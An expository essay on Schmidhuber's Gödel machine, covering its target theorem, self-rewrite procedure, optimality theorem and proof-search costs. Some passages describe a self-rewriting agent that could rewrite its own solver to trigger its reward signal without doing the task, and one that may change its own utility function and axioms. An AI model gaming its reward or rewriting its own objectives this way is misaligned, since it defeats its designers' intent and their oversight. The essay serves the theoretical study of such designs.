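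State2theorem therefore begins with a fixed test of whether the requested bits could change while it reads them, and does nothing if they could. The hardware can also copy its fastest registers to a reserved part of memory at regular intervals, so that their recent values are readable. Analysing the running code can sometimes reveal a value that cannot be read directly. Other values cannot be determined, and Schmidhuber compares this limit with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since in both cases the measurement disturbs the quantity it measures.

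These precautions deal with the timing of the reading, but they assume that the hardware works as described. If an electrical disturbance flipped a bit, state2theorem would record the wrong value, which might contradict a value that follows from the axioms. Schmidhuber concedes that all physical hardware makes errors. He proposes a probabilistic version in which formal statements are true only with some probability, and he thinks this may be the most realistic approach. He doesn't specify how probable a target theorem would have to be before check() acted on it.

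Inputs can cause a similar conflict. If the environment axioms state that the next input will be 1 and the machine reads 0, the observation contradicts the axioms. A probabilistic axiom is safer. If it gives the input 1 a probability of 0.998, a 0 is unlikely but does not contradict it.

### The target theorem

The machine rewrites itself only after a technique has proved a statement of one particular form:

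u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

*Switchbit* is a single bit of memory, initially 0, that represents the decision. If it is 1, the machine runs *switchprog* at time t₁. Otherwise it continues with its present software, which includes the search for other rewrites. The machine, environment and time are the same on both sides of the inequality, and only this bit differs. According to the theorem, switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than not switching.

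The formula refers to the rewrite program only as part of the state s(t₁), so the proof has to establish what *switchprog* will contain at time t₁. Target theorems differ only in the number t₁, so check() can easily recognise one.

The time t₁ lies in the future because a statement about the present moment would be out of date before the machine could act on it. In *The New AI*, an overview of his work, Schmidhuber notes that verifying the proof and transferring control use up part of the machine's life. A technique must therefore set t₁ late enough for the rest of the proof and the switch to be finished by then.

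Once check() recognises a target theorem, it calculates whether enough time remains to set *switchbit* before the clock reaches t₁. If not, check() exits and the proof has no effect. Otherwise it sets *switchbit* to 1, which no other instruction can do. It then reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, to ensure that the theorem's condition held at t₁. Finally, it transfers control to *switchprog*.

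Schmidhuber's description has a small gap, because check() doesn't read *switchbit* again before transferring control. If the description is taken literally, the machine would run *switchprog* even in the hypothetical case where the bit was 0 at t₁, so the two sides of the inequality would normally be equal. An implementation would need to test the bit again and transfer control only if it is still 1.

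Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. With this version, the machine adopts any rewrite that it can prove does no harm. Whether a rewrite goes ahead can therefore depend on which version the machine uses.

### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber's example of an easy target theorem concerns a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He argues that the change is certainly worth making, whatever the exact utilities are, because the time needed to make it is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. He gives no code or figures, so the following version uses invented numbers to trace the procedure.

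The machine has a lifetime of 10¹² steps and has reached step 5,000,000. One subroutine of its proof searcher looks up theorems in the list by number and takes 200 steps per call. The searcher starts a new proof technique, which writes a short program in the scratch area and copies it into *switchprog* with set-switchprog. If run, this program would replace the subroutine with a version that takes 100 steps per call.

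Next, it has to prove what the program would do. It calls get-axiom for the initial-state axioms that list the subroutine's original code, and state2theorem to confirm that the same code is still in memory. With the hardware axioms and apply-rule, it derives that the old and new versions give the same result on every input that can occur, and that the new one needs half as many steps. It also derives that replacing the code takes 10,000 steps. After 100 calls, the new version has saved that many steps, and the machine will make far more calls than that over the rest of its life.

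The technique now has to show that a faster search leads to more reward, which is less obvious than the example suggests. A faster search increases the reward only if it eventually finds something useful or if the solver can use the time saved. Otherwise, the 10,000 steps are lost. The proof therefore needs a premise about the task. In the Goldbach example, where the reward is 1/t, the rewrite could pass the saved steps to the solver, and an earlier solution would bring a higher reward. The technique would still have to prove that the extra steps improve the expected result. Under the relaxed target theorem, it is enough to prove that the change does no harm, provided the machine has nothing to earn during the 10,000 steps and loses nothing later because of the delay.

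Suppose the technique can supply what its version of the theorem requires. It estimates that the proof will be complete by step 5,040,000 and chooses t₁ = 5,050,000 to be safe. It derives the target theorem for this value at step 5,030,000 and calls check(), which confirms that the last line has the right form and that enough time remains, then sets *switchbit* to 1. After step 5,050,000 the machine runs *switchprog*. The program overwrites the subroutine, resets *switchbit* to 0 and returns control to the searcher, which resumes where it stopped and now finds theorems twice as fast.

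A later t₁ would have delayed the benefit of the change. If t₁ had been 5,030,000, the search would have found the proof too late, and a proof technique would have had to derive the theorem again for a later time.

This particular rewrite handed control back, but *switchprog* does not have to do so. A different *switchprog* could erase the searcher and install something else. The proof has to cover whatever happens after the switch, because the old software may no longer be there to intervene.

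### What the machine may rewrite

*Switchprog* may change almost everything in memory. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) excludes only parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input x. If a program could write to x, it could enter high rewards there. The rule F also stays fixed, although the machine may add to its hardware by acting in the world. In one of the paper's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it should spend 10 of them building faster computers.

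Small changes are often easier to justify than large ones. The machine might only alter how it divides its time between the solver and the proof searcher, or change the order in which the searcher tries techniques. It might make the solver perform experiments in the environment, if the information is worth more on average than the reward given up to get it. Schmidhuber describes an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now, and it can plan the details on the way.

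Schmidhuber expects most machines to keep and improve their proof searcher. But if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever, the machine may prove that it should delete the searcher, since further search would slow it down.

The machine can also change its axioms, provided it can prove from the old axioms that the change is useful. It might add a theorem it has already derived and often needs, so that later proofs can start from it. This saves time without making anything new provable. Switching to a stronger system of axioms is harder, because the machine would have to use the old axioms to justify relying on the new ones.

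The machine may replace its utility function and the form of its target theorem. Schmidhuber argues that it would not adopt a "bogus" function that promises huge rewards for doing nothing, because it judges the change by its present function. Suppose the present function counts the petrol a robot finds, and the new one would assign a value of a million to standing still. After the switch, the robot would stand still and find no petrol. This outcome has a low value under the present function, so no target theorem for the change is true, and a sound system can't prove one. But if the present function took long to calculate and a simpler one led to the same decisions, the machine could prove that switching would save time and so bring in more petrol.

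The rule protects the utility function as the designer wrote it, which may not be what the designer wanted. If the axioms count two input bits as a reward of 3, then any action that makes the environment send those bits has value, regardless of how it does so. A machine that found a way to trigger the signal without doing its task could prove, under its present utility function, that it should rewrite its solver to do so.

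### An earlier design that undid its mistakes

Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on self-modifying programs that used no proofs. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes its own policy and later undoes the changes that haven't improved its performance. Like the Gödel machine, this learner has a single life, and learning takes up part of it.

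Before each change, the success-story algorithm saves the old version of the affected parts on a stack. At certain checkpoints it compares average rewards. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, t′ the most recent checkpoint whose changes are still in force, and t″ the one before it, or 0 if there is none. The algorithm keeps the changes made since t′ only if

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

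The learner must have earned more reward per step since t′ than over the longer period since t″. Otherwise the algorithm restores the policy as it was before t′, removes that checkpoint and repeats the test with the previous one. Suppose a learner had earned 100 units of reward by step 1,000, when it made its first change, and has 250 by step 2,000. Its average since the change is 0.15 per step and its lifetime average is 0.125, so the change stays. If it had only 180 units by step 2,000, the averages would be 0.08 and 0.09, and the algorithm would undo the change.

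This measure also credits an early change with the rewards that later changes bring, since the average since t′ includes them. A change that brings no reward by itself but makes later learning easier can therefore be kept.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze of 23 × 23 fields, in which an agent had to find four goals at first and seven by the end. The agent could sense only whether the fields in front and to the sides were free. It found its routes with Levin search, and after each success it raised the probability of the instructions in the successful program. When the agent kept these probabilities from one set of goals to the next, the success-story algorithm reduced the total search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. At the end, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm. In one case, the agent had adapted so closely to its solution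 for the fifth goal that it was slow to find the sixth. After a long period without enough reward, the algorithm undid some of the adaptation, and the search for the sixth goal became faster.

The algorithm needs no axioms about the environment, but it has only one lifetime to learn from. It may keep a change because the environment happened to give more reward afterwards, and it may discard a good change because the reward came too late. The algorithm assumes that whatever has appeared useful so far deserves another chance, and Schmidhuber and colleagues describe this assumption as temporary. They don't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy or that its reward will keep increasing.

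A Gödel machine evaluates a change before making it, so it can reject a fatal one, whereas the success-story algorithm can measure a change only by making it and continuing to run. But the Gödel machine has no built-in way to undo a change. If a false axiom leads it to install bad software, it has no earlier version to restore unless *switchprog* saved one. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine "theoretically much more powerful", because past success doesn't prove that a change was the best available. He also suggests using the success-story algorithm as the initial solver, so that the machine can learn by trial and error until its proof searcher finds a better policy.

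## What the Gödel machine's optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that a Gödel machine makes "globally optimal", in answer to the objection that the machine might be greedy. Its proof searcher considers one *switchprog* at a time, and a program that accepts the first improvement it finds can get stuck with a mediocre one. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 assumes that the formal system can express the utility function and that its axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, if the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, starting that *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

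### The proof, step by step

A target theorem compares running the current *switchprog* at time t₁ with continuing to run the present software. If the machine continues, its searcher keeps looking for rewrites, and the machine will carry out any rewrite for which it proves a target theorem. The utility of continuing therefore includes the reward those later rewrites would bring, minus the reward lost while searching for them.

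A proof that switching is better therefore compares the current *switchprog* with all the later ones together, without listing them. In the last step, Schmidhuber argues that if the current *switchprog* were not the better choice, a searcher with consistent axioms could not have proved that it was.

Suppose, for example, that a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 unit per step. The searcher is evaluating rewrite A, which would earn 2 units per step but delete the searcher. If the machine rejected A, the searcher would find rewrite B after 100 steps, and B would earn 5 units per step.

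- Switching to A: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
- Continuing: 100 × 1 + 900 × 5 = 4,600

A greedy machine would compare A only with the present solver and accept it, but a Gödel machine would not, because the target theorem for A is false. A version of A that keeps the searcher would earn 100 × 2 + 900 × 5 = 4,700, which is more than continuing would earn. The machine can therefore make a small improvement before a larger one, as long as the first doesn't block the second. The value of switching also includes everything that happens after the switch, which is why Schmidhuber claims that one proof covers all later rewrites.

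The optimality theorem adds little to the target theorem, because its conclusion follows mostly from how utility is defined. To prove that switching to A is better than continuing to search, a proof technique must each time establish an upper limit on the value of everything the searcher might still find.

In some environments this is easy. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial solver is AIXItl, which earns no reward during its long set-up phase. If the axioms state that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward at every step, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. No later rewrite could earn more per step, so the proof need not cover any. A contributor to the online discussion *AI reflection problem* observes that the machine switches directly to the best strategy in such simple cases, but found no convincing argument in Schmidhuber's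 writings that the search would ever end in more complex ones.

### "At least as good"

Schmidhuber gives a similar theorem for the relaxed target theorem, which replaces > with ≥. It concludes that starting the present *switchprog* has at least as high a utility as waiting. The proof is the same, and the machine still can't discard a better rewrite that it would have found later, because the utility of waiting includes the value of that rewrite.

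But the relaxed version also applies to rewrites that achieve nothing. Suppose the axioms imply that the environment will never give another reward, whatever the machine does. Both sides of the comparison are then 0, so the machine can make no further rewrites under the strict version. Every rewrite, including one that fills the memory with zeros, is globally optimal under the relaxed version.

### What the optimum is relative to

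Rewrite A, which deleted the searcher, was a bad choice with 1,000 steps left. With only 120 steps left, it would earn 240 units, while continuing to search would earn 100 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 200. A is then globally optimal, because B would arrive too late to make up for the delay.

The result also depends on the searcher. Suppose the machine again has 1,000 steps left, but its searcher needs 900 of them to find B. Continuing the search is now worth 900 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 units, which is less than the 2,000 from switching to A. A is therefore optimal for a machine with this slow searcher, but not for an otherwise identical machine with a fast one. Schmidhuber states that the optimality is "with respect to whichever initial proof searcher we choose". Even a program that earned 50 units per step would not change the comparison if this searcher would never find it.

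Whether a *switchprog* is globally optimal also depends on the utility function. If waiting brings either 100 or 20 units with equal probability, its expected value is 60, so a *switchprog* certain to bring 70 is globally optimal under expected utility, even though waiting might have brought 100. Under worst-case utility, a certain 50 would be enough, because waiting might bring only 20.

Finally, the axioms determine which rewrites the machine can justify. This is a particular problem when the machine knows only that the probability distribution μ of its environment belongs to a set M. Suppose that a target theorem has to hold for every μ in M, and that M contains all computable distributions. Some environment in M gives high reward as long as the machine behaves as its old software would have, and gives none once it behaves differently. No rewrite that changes the machine's behaviour is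 better in that environment, so the machine can't prove a target theorem for any such rewrite. The designer can avoid this by assigning each environment in M a prior probability and averaging over them, but the optimum is then relative to those probabilities too. The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a later paper on self-modifying agents, calls Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs "underspecified", and that seems fair at least for the criterion's treatment of an unknown μ.

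### A globally optimal machine that does badly

Suppose a machine has two buttons and a lifetime of a million steps. Each press of the left button gives a reward of 1, and each press of the right button gives 10. The initial solver always presses the left button. The environment axioms specify only that some computable process determines the rewards.

The machine can use state2theorem to record that each past press of the left button yielded 1 unit. But no axiom connects past rewards with future ones, and the machine has no information about the right button, so the searcher never proves a target theorem and the solver never changes. If the machine divides its time equally between the solver and the searcher, and a press takes one step, it earns 500,000 units in its life. The same solver without a searcher would have earned a million, and a solver that pressed the right button would have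 earned ten million.

Theorem 4.1 still holds for this machine because it only concerns rewrites that a machine carries out, and this one carried out none. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments a machine can never prove a target theorem. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly note that a program that accepts changes on statistical evidence can avoid every bad change by rejecting all proposals. They therefore also measure how many improvements an acceptance rule accepts and the resources that testing uses.

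### When consistency is enough

The last step of Schmidhuber's proof is the weakest. He assumes that the axioms are consistent and concludes that the target theorem is true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same inference in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which extends Theorem 4.1 to another class of self-rewriting programs. They write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison".

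This makes no difference for some machines, such as one with a known lifetime of T steps in a deterministic environment that the axioms describe completely. One could calculate each side of the target theorem by simulating the machine and its environment up to step T. A formal system with hardware axioms and basic arithmetic can prove the result of any such simulation. If the system also proved that switching earns more when the simulation shows that it earns less, it would contain a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove a false target theorem of this kind.

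The argument only requires that the simulation exists, so it doesn't matter that running it might take longer than the machine's lifetime. The argument also works in an environment that involves chance, if the axioms state the probabilities as exact fractions and only finitely many things can happen at each step, because the expected utilities are then finite sums.

The argument fails for a machine with an unlimited lifetime. A counterexample uses the earlier program that goes through the proofs of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a proof of 0=1. At step 5,000 a machine must make an irreversible choice between 10 units immediately and 1,000 units when that program halts, with no other rewards available. The initial solver would take the 10 units, and the *switchprog* would wait for the 1,000. The machine's axioms describe its hardware and environment correctly, but they also include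 the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The whole system is still consistent, and it proves that the program will halt and therefore that switching is worth 1,000 units and continuing only 10. The machine switches and waits forever, so the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 is false even though both of its assumptions hold.

The same machine with a lifetime of a trillion steps would not make this mistake, because its axioms also prove, correctly, that the program won't have halted by then. In general, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can be wrong when it proves that a computation will halt at some unspecified time, because no finite calculation shows the opposite. But if it proves that a computation will never halt, the computation never does, because otherwise a record of its steps would prove that it halts, contradicting the first proof.

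General statements about environments can be wrong in a similar way. An axiom might state that every empty petrol depot eventually fills up again. This may be false of one depot, but no observation will ever contradict it, because the depot could still fill up tomorrow. The machine could wait beside it indefinitely without its axioms becoming inconsistent.

Theorem 4.1 needs a stronger assumption to cover such cases. It is enough to assume that the system is sound, or only that every target theorem it proves is true. The theorem is correct under either assumption, but then it follows almost immediately.

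A designer can't simply choose very weak axioms to be safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, describe a dilemma for agents that reason about their successors. If the reasoning is too powerful, it leads to inconsistencies and the agent may make obviously bad rewrites, but if it is too weak, the agent can't make even obviously good ones.

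### A valid proof about the wrong world

The examples so far assume that the hardware and environment axioms are true of the world. Neither consistency nor a correct theory of arithmetic guarantees this. In the finite case, the simulation models the machine and environment that the axioms describe, and the real ones may differ.

Suppose a robot has an axiom that there is a full petrol depot 40 kilometres away. It proves that it should rewrite its route planner and drive there. The proof is valid, but the depot closed last week. The robot will discover this only when it arrives with an empty tank.

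Probabilistic axioms make a contradiction less likely, but they can still be wrong. If the axioms give the depot a 90% chance of being open and the true chance is 20%, the robot may prove that the trip has the higher expected utility when it doesn't.

The assumption is easier to defend for the machine's own hardware than for its surroundings. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes first-order logic, the standard language for such axioms, as a "poor representational fit" to most real environments outside a computer chip. Schmidhuber responds to the more specific worry that the real world may not be computable by pointing out that physicists already use finite axioms and proofs to reason about real numbers, most of which no program can calculate. A machine could therefore reason about such a world, but its axioms would still have to be true.

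### Could a person do better?

Schmidhuber doesn't think the limits of provability should worry anyone, because people face them too. If there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, he writes, "humans cannot do much either". He thinks humans "better be" probabilistic Gödel machines themselves, but says he doesn't know whether they are.

People can accept a new axiom without deriving it from the old ones, though they can't find a proof that doesn't exist either. Suppose the earlier offer becomes a choice between 10 units with no conditions and 1,000 units with a fine of a million if the program ever finds a proof of 0=1 in Peano arithmetic. A machine whose arithmetic is no stronger than Peano arithmetic can't prove that the second option is better, since that would require proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Mathematicians accept its consistency without such a proof, so they could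 take the 1,000 units with confidence. The designer could add this belief to the machine's axioms, and the machine would then take the 1,000 units too, but the designer would have made a judgement that the machine could not have proved from its original axioms.

Most human decisions require neither a formal model nor a proof. A person with the two buttons would press the right one a few times, see that it paid 10 units each time and keep pressing it. Schmidhuber could answer that a proof about expected utility doesn't require certainty. With suitable prior probabilities for the possible environments, the machine could use the same few observations to prove that the right button is the better choice. He points out that the machine learning literature contains many proofs about methods for uncertain environments. Wu and colleagues agree that the Gödel machine can handle uncertainty in this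 way, but they think the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof when the change affects a complex learning system.

A Gödel machine could find it too if its initial solver learned by trial and error. This would make the machine more useful, but Theorem 4.1 would give no guarantee for what the solver learned.

The forum post *A flaw in the Gödel Machine may provide a formal justification* objects that ignoring a possible improvement for lack of a proof is an arbitrary decision. It proposes that the machine copy itself and change only one copy, though it acknowledges that copying uses resources. This would work for a program that can run twice on the same task, but a robot has one body and one life, so only one copy could control it at a time.

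Schmidhuber has reason to be cautious, since evidence short of proof often misleads. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds, using eight sampled comparisons to decide on each change. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that made the method worse or made no difference.

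Wu and colleagues' own method limits this risk over the whole sequence of changes. If the user accepts a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, the k-th test may have an error probability of 5% / (k(k + 1)). This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. The guarantee requires valid sampling and covers only the performance measure the user chose. The method compares the new version with the current one, whereas a target theorem compares the machine's entire future with and without the switch. The method doesn't guarantee that the program will find any improvement, but it lets the program adopt one without a proof.

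## Does proof search remove the brute-force cost or move it?

Theorem 4.1 covers the rewrites that a Gödel machine carries out, but not the time it needs to find them. Schmidhuber nevertheless presents the machine as a remedy for the enormous running times of Hutter's algorithms. The proof searchers in Hutter's fastest algorithm and in AIXItl are hardwired, so their slowdowns, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, are permanent. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, so in principle it could prove that a much faster one would be an improvement and install it, provided that such a searcher and such a proof exist.

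He also objects that Hutter's algorithm proves more than it needs to, because it looks for programs that are provably correct on every input, even when the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine with a single number to factor needs to prove only what affects its reward for that number. This could shorten the search considerably, since making a proof 20 bits shorter cuts a brute-force search for it by a factor of about a million. But a target theorem also has to account for everything the searcher might still find, which a proof that a factoring program is correct does not. The Gödel machine may therefore need a longer proof, even though it has only one number to factor.

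### BIOPS, the initial searcher

The machine has to start with a proof searcher, and Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques. The designer first gives every technique w a probability P(w). If the programming language has K equally likely instructions, a technique of ℓ instructions has probability K^(−ℓ).

The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, …. In phase i, BIOPS runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i · P(w) steps each. It undoes each technique's changes to the scratch area before starting the next. In phase 10, for example, a technique with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps and a technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one. The search continues until some technique derives a target theorem and check() transfers control to *switchprog*.

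In ordinary Levin search, a program produces the same result every time it runs. But in a Gödel machine, a proof technique can read the machine's inputs and other parts of its memory, which change as the machine runs. A technique that failed in phase 10 might succeed in phase 12 because the machine has observed something new.

Suppose that technique w needs f steps to prove a target theorem, whenever it starts. It succeeds in the first phase for which 2^i · P(w) ≥ f. Since 2^i doubles from one phase to the next, it is less than 2f/P(w) in that phase. The phase takes at most 2^i steps, because the probabilities of all the techniques add up to at most 1, and all the earlier phases together take fewer steps than that. Apart from the work of undoing changes, which might double the total, this gives

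search time < 4 · f / P(w).

Schmidhuber writes f(k) for the number of steps, where k measures the difficulty of the task, and gives the bound as O(f(k)/P(w)). He shortens this to O(f(k)) because P(w) doesn't depend on k. In this sense the searcher is as good as the best proof technique in the language. But the shorter formula hides the constant factor 1/P(w), and he objects to the same kind of hidden constant in Hutter's work. He concedes that the initial search is "merely O()-optimal" and relies on later rewrites to reduce the constant.

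### How long the first search takes

The factor 1/P(w) is easy to calculate for a small language. The figures in the table are for 16 equally likely instructions, a technique that runs for a million steps, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. They leave out the factor of up to 4 and the time spent undoing changes.

| Length of the technique | Factor 1/P(w) | Search time |
|---|---|---|
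| 10 instructions | 16¹⁰, about 10¹² | 1 second |
| 15 instructions | 16¹⁵, about 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
| 20 instructions | 16²⁰, about 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 30 instructions | 16³⁰, about 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last figure is about three million times the age of the universe, even though a 30-instruction program is very short. A technique would probably need many more instructions to write a faster version of a subroutine, prove that both versions give the same results and then prove that the change raises expected utility.

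*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses the same schedule for programs written in bits. A program finishes by phase i exactly when its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most i. In the table, each instruction counts as 4 bits, so 30 instructions make 120 bits. Running for a million steps adds about 20, so the technique succeeds in phase 140. Removing one instruction therefore saves as much search time as making the technique 16 times faster.

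The brute-force work can also lie almost entirely in the running time. A technique of perhaps 20 instructions could list all proofs in order of length, as Hutter's searcher does. It would have a fairly high probability but would run for an astronomical time before it reached a useful proof. Since BIOPS runs this technique along with all the others, it is slower than plain enumeration by at most a fixed factor, in this case about 10²⁴.

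When a long proof follows a pattern, BIOPS can be much faster than a searcher that lists raw proofs, like Hutter's. Suppose the 30-instruction technique uses a loop to write a proof of 100,000 bits. Hutter's searcher might have to check about 10³⁰¹⁰³ candidates before it reached this proof, while BIOPS finds the technique in about 10⁴² steps. Neither search could finish on any real computer.

If a proof has no pattern, the technique must specify each axiom and each rule in turn, so it is hardly shorter than the proof. Most strings of symbols have no pattern. There are about 2¹²⁰ techniques of up to 30 instructions, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. But useful proofs are not random strings, and mathematicians often reuse methods. Schmidhuber claims only that short techniques can produce "certain long proofs", and whether the proof of a useful rewrite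 is one of them depends on the machine's axioms and task.

### The argument that the cost has only moved

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes Gödel machines as a variant of brute-force Levin search, which is optimal in theory but "not computationally feasible in practice". He also reports that Nivel and Thórisson, who study programs that program themselves, reject proofs of correctness in favour of experiments because they consider experiments the only tractable approach.

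Yampolskiy's description is loose. He has the search consider all pieces of source code up to some size and select one that is provably better, which is closer to AIXItl than to BIOPS. He also states that the method is sure to find a better program if one exists, although a Gödel machine misses every improvement that it can't prove. And he doesn't discuss whether a machine that rewrites its own searcher could escape the cost. An argument that it can't, at least in general, has three premises:

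1. The unimproved searcher must find the first useful rewrite.
2. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the shortest technique that can prove the target theorem.
3. Nothing guarantees that this technique is short.

If the premises are true, a Gödel machine may face the same kind of computational burden as Hutter's algorithms before it makes its first rewrite. Its ability to improve its proof searcher doesn't help until then.

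A longer technique can be quicker to find than a shorter one if it runs much faster. The formula for the search time also gives only an upper limit, because many techniques stop with an error after a few instructions and BIOPS doesn't have to try their continuations. But the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length unless nearly every false start fails immediately.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber writes that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe", and that Levin search and Hutter's algorithm may therefore be regarded as academic exercises. With 16 equally likely instructions, BIOPS reaches a constant of 2⁵⁰⁰ when the proof technique is 125 instructions long. Schmidhuber also estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the known physical limits, might take a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰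 steps. A 300-bit program with the same runtime would remain out of reach for centuries. In the 16-instruction language, these programs would be 50 and 75 instructions long.

### Starting with a cheap rewrite

Schmidhuber expects small changes to be easier to justify, and Yampolskiy suspects that proving something again for slightly modified code is easier than proving it for completely new code. The machine could therefore begin with a small change that has a short proof, then use the resulting faster searcher to find the next change, and so on.

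How much this helps depends on the kind of change. A searcher that runs twice as fast completes one more phase in roughly the same time. To reach techniques one instruction longer in the same time, a searcher using the 16-instruction language must become 16 times faster, which takes four doublings. Going from 10 instructions to 30 would take 80 doublings. Yampolskiy suggests that a program that optimises code for speed, applied to its own code, might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

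A rewrite that changes the probabilities can do much more. Schmidhuber expects a machine to make this kind of change, among others. Suppose the searcher came to use only 4 of the 16 instructions, with equal probability. A technique of 30 such instructions would have a factor of 4³⁰, about 10¹⁸, and the search would take 13 days instead of 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

But the machine would have to prove in advance that this change was worth making. The change would make it impossible to find any technique that needed one of the other 12 instructions, so the proof would need a premise about which techniques are likely to succeed, such as an axiom that future target theorems will resemble past ones. Before its first success, the machine has no past target theorems to learn from, so the designer would have to supply this premise.

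### Reusing earlier techniques

The "bias" in BIOPS is the designer's choice of probabilities. Schmidhuber calls a searcher n-bias-optimal if, within any total time T, it is certain to solve a problem that has a solution p satisfying

time to create and test p ≤ P(p) · T / n.

An ideal searcher has n = 1 and gives each candidate a share of the search time equal to its probability. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber emphasises that bias-optimality, unlike optimality in the O( ) sense, takes huge constant slowdowns into account. This is true of n, which has to be small for the result to mean much, but the definition still includes the factor 1/P(p). Even a searcher with n = 1 can therefore take longer than the age of the universe if its designer gave the right answer a very low probability.

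The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tries to raise that probability through experience. It solves tasks in a fixed order and freezes each successful program, so that later programs can call it or edit a copy of it but can't overwrite it. On each new task, it spends half its time testing continuations of the most recently frozen program and half testing new programs, which can also use the frozen code. The beginning of a program may also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

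Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. He counts a factor of 2 each for splitting the time in half, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and undoing changes. Under the stricter count used above for BIOPS, the doubling can contribute a factor of up to 4, which raises the total to as much as 16. Either total is negligible next to 10³⁶.

He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. OOPS started with about 70 instructions and could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer.

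Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier series of tasks, in which it had to write n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days it found a short recursive program, one that calls itself, that worked for every n. Within a few more days it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi that solved every case up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes over a billion moves. The first three of this program's ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, and the other seven build the solver. According to Schmidhuber, the training made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from years to days.

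Experience can therefore reduce a constant that the O( ) notation ignores. But much of the saving in this experiment came from Schmidhuber, who chose the training tasks and their order and raised the probabilities of some relevant instructions by hand. He warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than the final task alone, and OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks when it has only a hard one. He also considers keeping only the seven instructions that the solver needs, which would have required knowing the answer. The solver's probability would then have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times the 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ it had after the training.

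In a Gödel machine, OOPS would reuse the techniques that proved earlier target theorems, provided that the machine's rewrites had left OOPS in place. Schmidhuber therefore offers it as a way to speed up the search for the second and later target theorems. OOPS has nothing to reuse in the search for the first. The designer could give it simpler theorems to practise on, but would then have to know which theorems make good practice.

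Later proof searches can benefit from earlier ones. Schmidhuber points out that real problems are rarely random, so they are more likely than randomly chosen ones to have something useful in common. Successive rewrites of one machine should be closely related, since every proof about its software relies on the same facts about how the hardware carries out instructions. A technique for deriving those facts could be reused in many later proofs.

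### Giving the machine better axioms

The designer can also shorten the first proof by adding useful theorems to the axioms, so that techniques don't have to derive them. If this reduced the shortest adequate technique from 30 instructions to 10, the search in the table would take one second instead of 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add, which he calls the one practical question that remains.

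Choosing what to add is difficult because every addition has a drawback. To fetch an axiom, a technique has to calculate its number, and large numbers generally take more instructions to calculate than small ones, so the designer must decide which axioms come first in the list. New instructions make the existing ones less likely. Suppose the designer increases the number of equally likely instructions from 16 to 32. If the new ones shorten the technique from 30 instructions to 10, the search takes about 19 minutes. If they don't help with this proof, the technique still has 30 instructions and the search takes about a billion times longer than it did with the original 16.

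In OOPS, Schmidhuber allows a single instruction to stand for a large program, such as a theorem prover. BIOPS would never find a prover of several thousand instructions by trial and error, but if the designer supplied one, a proof technique could call it with one instruction. The search would then be as good as the prover, and the designer would have solved much of the problem before the machine started.

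### The lever

In Schmidhuber's lever example, a short proof lets the machine abandon AIXItl's set-up phase and press a lever for reward. This is his most direct case of a Gödel machine avoiding a huge constant.

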